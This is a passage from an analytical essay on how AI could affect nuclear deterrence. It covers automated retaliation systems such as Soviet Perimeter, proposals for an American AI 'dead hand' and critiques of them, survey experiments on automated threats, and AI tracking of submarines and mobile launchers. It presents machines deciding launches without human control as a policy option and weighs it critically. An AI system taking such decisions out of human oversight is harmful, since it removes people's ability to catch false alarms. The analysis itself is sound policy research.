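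People who have doubts also need the authority to act on them. In June 1980 the American checklists had no step for reporting that an officer distrusted the display, and it would be simple to add one. Chatham House notes that the Soviet military reprimanded Petrov for not following protocol, a penalty unlikely to encourage other officers to act on their doubts. RSIS cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded a submarine captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Historians disagree about the details, but Arkhipov could help only because the captain had to take his objection seriously. Giving every launch crew the authority to refuse would weaken the threat of retaliation, so that authority belongs mainly with those who assess warnings and advise leaders.

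All of these measures depend on leaders having enough time. A second sensor is no use to a leader who must decide before its data arrives, and an adviser cannot raise doubts on a call that has already ended. Software may save a few minutes, but a government can gain hours by planning to wait until warheads have landed before it retaliates. A state that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders in the first strike cannot risk waiting, and neither better training nor more careful software would change that.

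## Why a state might give up human control on purpose

Those who expect people to keep the launch decision assume that governments want them to. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to automate retaliation. Deterrence theory offers another reason, because a threat can be less believable when a leader can choose not to carry it out.

### The commitment problem

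Suppose an attacker destroys most of a country's missile silos and air bases but spares its cities, and keeps enough missiles in reserve to destroy the cities later. The country's president could still retaliate with submarines. But retaliation would not bring back the dead, and the attacker would probably respond by destroying the cities. A president who cared only about saving lives would hold back. If the attacker can predict this, the submarines may fail to deter the attack even though they work perfectly.

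Nuclear deterrence faces a commitment problem. Before an attack, a state wants its enemy to believe that it will retaliate, but after one it may gain nothing by doing so, and the enemy can foresee this. Human discretion therefore weakens the threat to retaliate against a real attack, even though it helps when an alarm is false. Waltz would reply that no attacker could be sure of the victim's restraint, and McDermott that the desire for revenge would overcome any restraint. A state could also solve the problem by taking the choice away from people altogether. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

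A leader may also be willing to retaliate but unable to, because the first strike has killed them or cut their communications. A state worried about this needs some way to pass on the leader's authority, which can leave the decision to another person. This takes less automation than guarding against a leader who loses their nerve, which requires taking the decision away from everyone.

### Leaving something to chance

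Schelling (1980) described a way to make a threat credible without making it certain to be carried out, in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960). In his best-known illustration, which History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells, two climbers are roped together at the edge of a crevasse, and one wants the other to give way in an argument. Threatening to jump is not credible, because both would die. Moving closer to the edge is more credible, because either climber might slip without choosing to.

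Suppose the second climber counts giving way as a loss of 10 and falling as a loss of 100. That climber should give way once holding out carries more than a 10 per cent chance of a fall. The first climber runs the same risk, so the contest favours whoever will tolerate more of it. But the danger has to be real. If the second climber gives way only after facing a 10 per cent risk, one such contest in ten will kill both climbers. In a nuclear crisis, a government can increase the shared risk by raising alert levels or giving local commanders the authority to fire.

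Strategists also compare such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The numbers below are invented, with the first driver's result given first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

With these numbers, a driver should keep going only if more than 99 per cent sure that the other will swerve. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can no longer hope that this driver will swerve and has to choose between losing 1 by swerving and losing 100 in a crash. The other driver therefore swerves, and the one who gave up control wins.

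In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it go and still has time to swerve. If both drivers do it at once, they crash. An automated nuclear threat has the same limits. It cannot influence an enemy who does not know about it, and if both sides automate their threats, neither could be able to stop.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer commits a leader more firmly than other methods do. After a public threat or a high alert, someone must still decide to launch. But people have to build the computer system and switch it on, and they may be able to override it.

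### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer than any other known state to building such a machine. Perimeter, or Dead Hand, entered service in 1985, when American submarine missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten Soviet command posts at short notice. Schwartz and Horowitz outline how it worked, and Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, gave further details in an interview. In their version:

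1. A senior official switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they detected one, the system checked its communication links with the military leadership.
4. If the links worked and no more signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down.
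5. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

The officers in the bunker could then launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

People therefore had to act at the beginning and the end. The officers in the bunker would have had formal authority but little information on which to base a judgement. They would have known that sensors had registered an explosion and that contact with Moscow had been lost, but perhaps not who had attacked or why. A terrorist bomb in Moscow during a crisis might have looked much the same as an enemy strike.

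Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a fully automatic version ever existed. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the system would launch every missile automatically. That same year Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on strategy, said the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said engineers had designed one but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

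More recent accounts mostly describe a semi-automatic system. The journalist David Hoffman, whose history of the programme the Council on Foreign Relations cites, reports that Soviet planners considered leaving the launch order to a computer alone but rejected the idea and kept the duty officers. The Russian military says that Perimeter still works, and a former commander of the missile forces says it has been improved, but nobody outside Russia can say whether the improvements reduced the human role.

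Perimeter reacted to nuclear explosions, not to warnings of approaching missiles, and Yarynich thought this made it a safeguard against haste. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he was killed. If Yarynich was right, some automation gave leaders more time to use their judgement. This is probably the best argument for such a system, though it depends on leaders trusting the machine enough to wait.

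Perimeter was a poor way to win a game of chicken, because Soviet officials did not openly acknowledge it until the early 1990s. It seems to have been mainly insurance against the death of the leadership. The United States eventually learned of it and, according to Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If so, Perimeter influenced American policy only once it was no longer secret.

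### The proposal for an American equivalent

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argue in their article that the United States may need an automated system of its own. They are concerned about "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut this to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without any warning. An enemy could use such weapons to destroy the command system before the president had decided how to respond.

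Lowther and McGiffin consider four remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways. It could plan to strike first if intelligence indicated that an attack was coming. It could station missiles close to its rivals, so that the rivals faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate. Or it could build a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI fails often and say that their main concern is the shrinking time to respond, whichever remedy the government chooses.

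They gave more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In peacetime, a new president would study possible attacks with advisers and select a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the chosen response during an attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response by itself. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy so, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel in full view of the other driver. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not.

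In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin answer that AI would have no decision-making authority, because the president would already have chosen the response. But even if a president decides in advance how to respond to an attack on the missile fields, in automatic mode the machine still decides whether such an attack is happening. That was the judgement at stake in every past false alarm. By contrast, Perimeter, at least as Yarynich described it, waited for explosions and then left the last step to officers.

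The safeguards also conflict with the purpose of automation, which is to respond faster than a person could. Lowther and McGiffin want to keep the American practice of confirming infrared detections by radar, but they also argue that the newest weapons are hard for radar to detect. A machine that requires both sensors may therefore wait as long as a person would, while one that acts on a single sensor loses the best protection against a false alarm. Using algorithms of different designs would help less than a second sensor, because they could all receive the same misleading data.

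O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that the danger has grown much. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic weapon that glides to its target after a rocket launch, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary missile and so gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can destroy a port but cannot reach a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast have threatened Washington for decades. He believes Russia designed its new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, and that American submarines at sea could still retaliate.

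O'Brien also doubts that a machine could interpret a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin mention a computer that mastered the board game Go, but in Go both players can see every piece. In a crisis, an enemy feeds false data to sensors, and a conventional war may destroy the satellites and communication lines on which the system depends. People would struggle with this too, but making the system tolerate missing data would slow it down, and speed was the reason for building it. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but better software cannot recover data from a destroyed satellite.

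He suggests cheaper alternatives. The government could build more mobile command posts, enable the president's aircraft to refuel in flight, or give submarine captains sealed instructions to open if the government has been destroyed, as Britain does with its "letters of last resort". These measures would address the loss of the leadership while still relying on a person to act. They would do little for silo missiles that an enemy might destroy within minutes, where the case for speed is strongest. Even there, automatic retaliation would not stop warheads already in flight, so it could save American lives only by deterring the attack or destroying missiles the enemy had not yet fired.

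### When automation adds deterrence

A simple calculation shows when more certain retaliation would change an attacker's decision. Suppose an attacker gains 1 if it goes unpunished and loses 100 if the victim retaliates. If the chance of retaliation is p, the attacker can expect

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100.

This is negative once p exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the gain is 20, the threshold is 20/120, or about 17 per cent. These thresholds are slightly lower than those from the earlier formula, p × C > G, because the attacker now also loses its gain when the victim retaliates.

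Now suppose that a first strike has an 80 per cent chance of cutting leaders off from their forces, and that a leader who could still give orders would retaliate half the time. The chance of retaliation under human control is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Suppose an automated system would raise it to 90 per cent, and that the attacker knows both figures:

| Attacker's gain | Retaliation needed to deter | Human control (10%) | Automation (90%) | What automation adds |
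|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Deterred | Deterred | Only accident risk |
| 20 | 17% | Not deterred | Deterred | Deterrence and accident risk |
| 1,000 | 91% | Not deterred | Not deterred | Only accident risk |

The first row fits Waltz's view that even a doubtful nuclear threat is enough to deter. The last row might describe a leader who expects to lose everything anyway. Automation helps only between these extremes, for instance when an attacker believes that the victim is about to strike and that hitting first would avoid much of the damage. Threats on behalf of allies, which are harder to believe, may also belong between them.

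Even in the middle row, the state needs to raise the chance of retaliation only from 10 per cent to above 17 per cent, not to near certainty. Sealed instructions on submarines might achieve that, and a machine would then add no further deterrence against this attacker.

The extra deterrence must also outweigh the risk of accidents. Suppose an attack like the one in the middle row would happen once every 500 years on average without automation. If an accidental nuclear war would be equally bad, automation is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one such war every 500 years on average. A state could reduce the risk by switching the system on only in crises, as the Soviet Union reportedly planned to do. But sensors are also most likely to pick up unusual military activity during a crisis, and a machine could misread it.

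Accident risk can weaken deterrence itself. Suppose the attacker in the middle row thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine will fire at it even if it does nothing. Restraint then carries an expected loss of 10, which makes attacking comparatively less bad and raises the threshold for deterrence from 17 to 25 per cent. A machine that was 90 per cent likely to retaliate would still deter this attacker. But deterrence depends on the difference between what happens after an attack and what happens without one, so a machine that fires in both cases gives an enemy little reason not to attack.

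### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version people kept control of the weapons, while in the other AI would launch them automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

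In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, since a real system might allow an override. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

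| Effect of automation | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | About 39% either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO complies | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

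In the first experiment, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the other threat. Overall support for defying Putin stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence on automation "somewhat inconsistent". As the table shows, the second group found the automated threat more credible but was not clearly more willing to give in, while the MPs were more willing to give in but did not find it more credible.

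The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with one, and so chosen to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down against an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but Schwartz and Horowitz thought of them after seeing the results and did not test them. A difference of 9 points among 117 MPs is also only ten or eleven people.

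The accident figures complicate the idea that automation makes threats work by raising their credibility. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO defied Putin and by about 13 if it obeyed. On average, automation did not make defiance look more dangerous relative to obedience, so a participant who followed the calculation above would have no new reason to give in. Perhaps people recoiled from anything that seemed to make nuclear war more likely, which is close to how Schelling's climber wins. But the climber's rival can end the danger by giving way, and these participants seem to have thought that much of the danger would remain even if NATO obeyed.

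A leader may also get much of the benefit by making an explicit nuclear threat that humans still control. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), compared both nuclear threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After the vague warning, 35 per cent of the first group thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not if NATO acted, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Among the MPs, an explicit threat under human control reduced support for defying Putin by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat reduced support by only another 0.18 points.

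Participants in the experiments answered a questionnaire, and few if any would decide on war in a real crisis. Reading both versions may have led MPs to exaggerate the contrast, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this is a minor problem. The scenario also concerned an aggressor trying to keep what it had seized, so the results provide little evidence about whether an automated system would deter a nuclear attack on the state that built it. If the results are correct, they suggest that the machine Lowther and McGiffin want for defence could also be useful to an invader.

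### Bluffing and keeping a free hand

Participants knew from the scenario that the automated system was real, but a government would have to judge for itself whether another state's claim to have one was true. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that a state would be unlikely to share the source code as proof, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation helps in a crisis, a state also has an incentive to falsely claim to have an automated system and avoid the danger of building one. A public announcement or a test might make the claim more believable, and foreign intelligence might confirm it or expose it as false.

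The claim need not be very believable to matter. With the figures used above, retaliation is 10 per cent likely under human control and 90 per cent likely from a machine, and the attacker with a gain of 20 is deterred if it puts the chance of retaliation above 17 per cent. It would reach that level if it thought there was about an 8 per cent chance that the machine existed. This makes bluffing attractive, but rivals know that and will discount the claim. They may also put their own forces on higher alert, which the bluffer did not want. In August 2025, after Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand in an online quarrel, Donald Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. This was only an exchange of words between politicians, but it did not suggest that mentioning the system makes an opponent back down.

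A state that really automates its threat faces a different difficulty, because most leaders want to be able to change their minds. A line such as "the first use of strike aircraft" becomes less clear if a single pilot strays across a border, or if the enemy offers a ceasefire while its aircraft are still in the air. A leader who still controlled the response could overlook the incident or accept the offer. An override would preserve that control, but an enemy who knew about it could hope that the leader would use it. The president's power to switch Lowther and McGiffin's system back to manual would create the same doubt.

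Leaders have nevertheless given up some control when they feared losing all of it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to subordinates in various circumstances. Such pre-delegation requires trust in those subordinates, which a dictator who fears a coup may lack. Singer expects authoritarian rulers to keep the decision for themselves because they dislike sharing power. But since a machine, unlike a general, has no ambitions of its own, the same dislike could then lead them to favour automation.

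Schwartz and Horowitz think automation would also tempt a government that was losing a war and willing to gamble. They recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike capability so that leaders have less reason to fear a disarming attack, the fear that led to Perimeter. This would do less to dissuade a state like the Russia in their experiments, which already has missile submarines and would automate its nuclear threat because its enemies doubted that Putin would carry it out.

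## Dangers that human control of launch does not remove

A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has a reason to automate retaliation. The same doubt can make a leader who keeps full control of the weapons more likely to use them. Singer argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always come down to human decisions about politics and war, and he is right as long as people keep the launch decision. But even if AI plays no part in that decision, it can change the military situation that leaders are responding to. A leader who learned that an enemy could now find the country's missiles might reason carefully from accurate information and still conclude that waiting was more dangerous than launching.

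### Why a leader in full control might strike first

Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 if the enemy strikes first, and 95 by striking first, since most of the enemy's weapons would survive and retaliate. If neither side attacks, the leader loses nothing. Striking first then makes sense only if the leader is more than 95 per cent sure that the enemy is about to attack. Now suppose that better tracking would let the leader destroy most of the enemy's weapons, so that striking first costs only 30. The leader should attack if

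chance of an enemy attack × 100 > 30,

which means at anything above 30 per cent.

The enemy can make the same calculation. It knows that the leader now needs less evidence to attack, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Both leaders in the example are calculating correctly, and no machine decides anything. The example leaves out moral scruples and doubts about whether the tracking works, either of which might hold a leader back.

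A frightened government can also respond without attacking. Trinkunas and Lin, in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expect that states might adopt a policy of launching on warning, lower their threshold for using nuclear weapons or pre-delegate launch authority. These policies protect the threat of retaliation but make a mistaken launch more likely.

How likely AI is to create such fears depends mostly on whether it can find hidden weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined this in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, and in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Mutual assured destruction means each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to end it: destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that would order retaliation,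 or intercept the missiles that survive.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they can hide in tunnels and forests. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to finding these trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. Horowitz adds that drones could watch launchers for long periods while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence almost in real time.

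But knowing where a launcher is does not destroy it. The attacker has to pass the location to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the launcher drives away. Suppose a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The attacker would need this many warheads to be sure of destroying one launcher:

| Time from last sighting to impact | Area the launcher could have reached | Warheads needed |
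|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 13 sq km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 314 sq km | At least 12 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 sq km | At least 100 |

These figures are invented, and they overstate the difficulty for a launcher confined to a few roads. But they show why better detection alone may achieve little. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so unless the attacker can correct its aim in flight, even a perfect sighting at launch will be badly out of date by then.

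Gaps in coverage have the same effect. A research proposal published as the Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example* criticises scholars for playing down regular gaps of tens of minutes, in which a launcher can move tens of kilometres unseen. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that the literature assumes launcher crews will operate badly, and that simple changes in their operations can keep the missiles safe today. For example, crews can move in short bursts at night or under cloud, and engineers can hang netting over roads. In a crisis, a state could also shoot down satellites to create gaps.

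Decoys work because the attacker needs to find every launcher. Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, and software classifies 90 per cent of each correctly. The software flags 90 launchers and 90 decoys as real, and misses 10 launchers. If engineers make it more sensitive, so that it flags 99 launchers but also half the decoys, the attacker must hit 549 targets and still misses one launcher.

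Faster weapons could help the attacker. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States could use conventional weapons that circle near the launchers until they receive an order. He imagines a president approving a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons then finding and hitting individual targets. The delay could then shrink from half an hour to a few minutes. Existing pledges of human control over nuclear use would not cover these weapons, because they would not be nuclear.

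Mobile launchers are also easier to destroy in peacetime. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China usually keep theirs at base, so an attacker who achieved complete surprise would hardly need to track them. Dispersing the launchers removes that weakness, but in a crisis the rival may see dispersal as preparation to fire. A rival already considering an attack also has a reason to strike before the launchers leave.

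### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and a modern submarine makes very little noise in an ocean full of other sounds. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other.

AI might help detect submarines by combining weak signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake that satellite radar might detect. Each signal may be unconvincing alone, but software could compare them with sonar data and find a pattern that human analysts would miss. Horowitz describes sensors that warn of submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He also cites an American naval research programme that sought to build ocean datasets and train software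 to track better than people.

Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) proposes a larger system for tracking submarines. Radar satellites would look for wakes, and others would use lidar (pulses of light that measure distance) to find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, since satellites could locate them only temporarily. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang are more cautious in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), where they describe lidar and magnetic detection as immature and expect AI to threaten mobile launchers before submarines.

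The drones may be the weakest part of the plan. A small drone has limited power, so it cannot go far or sustain a high speed, and it struggles to send data through water without surfacing or giving itself away. Horowitz thinks watching even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve, as well as AI. Some sensors would need to be in waters that the other side patrols, where it could remove them. Submarine crews could also jam sensors or release decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

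Former officials disagree about how soon AI could make submarines easier to find. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that the United States cannot count on hiding such large vessels even for the next 5 to 10 years, because AI is so good at separating signals from noise. Vaddi does not think transparent oceans are close, but says that a 10 per cent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. McGuire's argument is strongest if existing sensors already record traces of submarines that nobody can yet recognise, because better software cannot help if the sensors record nothing useful. Outsiders cannot tell whether such traces exist, because navies keep their data secret.

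Winter-Levy cites research showing that the American navy tracked Soviet submarines better between the 1960s and the 1980s than most people realise, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States could never expect to destroy all the submarines, but the episode shows that a country's submarines can be vulnerable for years before it solves the problem.

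### How survival depends on shared weaknesses

Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of a country's four submarines, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of destroying them all is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. If the chance for each rises to 90 per cent, the attacker destroys all four about 66 per cent of the time.

These results assume that the four attempts succeed or fail separately. Suppose instead that the attacker depends on a single new detection method, which has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, it exposes every submarine, and if it fails, it exposes none. Each submarine still has an even chance of surviving, but the chance of losing all four is now 50 per cent. Building more submarines would not help:

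| Chance of destroying each submarine | All lost, out of 4 | All lost, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, independent | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90%, independent | 66% | 43% |
| 50%, one shared breakthrough | 50% | 50% |

A country can protect its deterrent better by having more than one kind of weapon. If it has four submarines and 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and 98 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker destroys all the launchers about 36 per cent of the time, but both forces only about 24 per cent of the time. Britain has only submarines, and often just one of its four is at sea, so the survival of its deterrent could depend on that one.

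AI could undermine this protection if one system found both submarines and launchers, as Pimpale expects radar satellites to do. But an attacker who relied on one system would also be exposed to its faults. If the defender had found a way to deceive it, the whole attack could fail, and the attacker might learn this only after launching.

### The dispute over mutual assured destruction

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press predicted in 2006 that technology would end mutual assured destruction and, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, repeated the prediction 17 years later. It was premature the first time. It may still be right now, but this record is a reason to ask what AI would change.

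Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could make nuclear forces easier to find, but probably not well enough to make a disarming strike safe. An attacker has to overcome submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment, without having tested the whole operation, while the defender only has to create doubt, often cheaply. They also cite Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, who argues that AI could improve deception as much as detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine". For instance, software could mislead an attacker's search software by choosing where to place decoys and when to move launchers.

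Geist also argues that some search problems may be too complex even for very advanced AI. Winter-Levy hesitates to go that far. To protect deterrence, such a limit would have to rule out approximate solutions as well as perfect ones, since an attacker might accept a method that was usually right.

Pimpale disagrees mainly about cost, arguing that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival has no comparable AI, the advantage shifts to the defender. Pimpale thinks AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s.

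His evidence comes from two companies that launch rockets. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent, and production for the rest. Even if AI eliminated the first two categories, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the current total, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about two-thirds or more. Pimpale replies that much of what these companies pay for parts covers the suppliers' own research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over 100,000 dollars although its physical parts may cost a few thousand. This is a fair point, but a programme building tens of thousands of interceptors would probably spend a larger share on materials and factories than two young rocket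 companies do.

Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike more attractive. Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Against 300 missiles, they would stop about 24. If a first strike had already destroyed 270 of the missiles, the interceptors could reduce the remaining 30 to about 10, assuming one warhead on each missile and no decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are cheaper than interceptors. A rival could also alter its missile tests to mislead the software that learns from them, or bypass the defences with underwater drones or a smuggled weapon.

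Rivals might not notice an improvement in software that analyses data a state already collects, whereas they would see thousands of satellites and interceptors being built and would have years to respond. Winter-Levy considers an unnoticed improvement one of the more dangerous possibilities, because a state could become vulnerable without knowing it. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress creates military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. If AI systems went from below human ability to far above it within months, rivals would have little time to adapt, though the leading state would still need to test its plans and retrain its forces.

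Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument for the next few years, because a disarming strike requires equipment that nobody has built. The question is more open for the mid-2030s, because their case depends on defenders continuing to respond to new threats. Pimpale gives a plausible reason why a country that fell far behind in AI might be unable to afford those responses.

### Command networks and weapons with two roles

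A state could try to prevent retaliation by attacking a rival's nuclear command networks. Winter-Levy thinks AI would do little against the deepest command bunkers, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. He considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to help, but also the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might delay a response long enough for other weapons to arrive. But states protect these networks unusually well and duplicate many of them, an intruder risks discovery for as long as it remains inside, and nobody can rehearse the attack on the real system. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation, because Britain's sealed letters and Russia's Perimeter are meant to allow a response when command has been lost.

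The fear of such an attack may be more dangerous than the attack itself. In Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that states worried about their command systems may require fewer steps to launch a counterattack. Each step they remove is a lost chance to notice a false alarm. An intruder who only wants to gather intelligence can cause the same fear, since the victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. In the war game with cyber exploits, the greater danger came from players who trusted their exploit too much.

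Conventional war can threaten nuclear forces even if nobody intends it to. Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. If one state protects its aircraft by destroying a radar that its enemy also uses to detect nuclear missiles, the enemy may see the attack as the first step towards a nuclear strike. This could happen even with human leaders on both sides in full control of their nuclear weapons.

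Klare and Liang worry that AI planning software could make this mistake more likely. Military staff normally check how a proposed strike would affect the enemy's nuclear forces. Software trained on poor data might give that effect too little weight and recommend striking a radar only because that would help in the battle. The danger would grow if autonomous weapons then carried out the plan with little further review. Better software could also reduce the risk by flagging nuclear roles that a hurried officer had overlooked, if intelligence agencies know which targets have one.

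Drones raise a related problem. A reconnaissance drone deep inside a country might be looking for conventional targets, but if it flies near mobile nuclear missiles, their crews may mistake it for an attack drone. A software fault could also make it crash into a launcher. The Arms Control Association paper recommends binding rules requiring any autonomous weapon to shut down if it loses contact with its operators. Horowitz suggests that states share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, under an agreement modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. This would work best in peacetime, when governments have less to hide and more time to explain an accident.

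### Arms races

A state can respond to better tracking by building more weapons. Suppose it wants 10 launchers to survive a first strike. The state needs 20 if an attacker can destroy half of them, but 100 if the attacker can destroy 90 per cent. The extra 80 only restore the state's old security, but a rival whose tracking works less well than the state feared sees a force five times as large, which could be meant for a first strike.

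The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* links the spread of military AI to a three-way competition between the United States, Russia and China. Equal forces can satisfy two rivals, but three cannot each have as many warheads as the other two combined. AI did not create this problem, but fear that it will make some weapons vulnerable gives each state another reason to build more.

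Racing to counter better detection can preserve deterrence but make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy gives the example of mobile launchers that drive faster to avoid detection and are therefore more likely to crash. Crews might also communicate less often so that an enemy cannot intercept their signals, which makes it harder for leaders to correct a mistake. Klare and Liang expect that a state whose launchers suddenly became easier to find might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning.

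States may react to AI before it can undermine their nuclear deterrents. Pimpale expects that states will enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and target their rivals' satellites and chip factories if they merely believe AI will undermine their deterrent. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, similarly expect states to take serious risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) puts that ability in doubt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers threaten to sabotage one another's advanced AI projects to deter attempts at dominance. A human would presumably order an attack on a data centre, but that would be a different decision from launching a nuclear weapon, and the attack could start a war that leads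 to a nuclear launch.

Vaddi suggests that AI could also slow the arms race. If a conventional weapon could reliably destroy a mobile launcher, the United States would no longer need to reserve two or three nuclear warheads for it and might eventually manage with a smaller arsenal. But the owner of the launcher would be no safer, and might build more launchers in response.

### Horowitz's thesis about second-strike confidence

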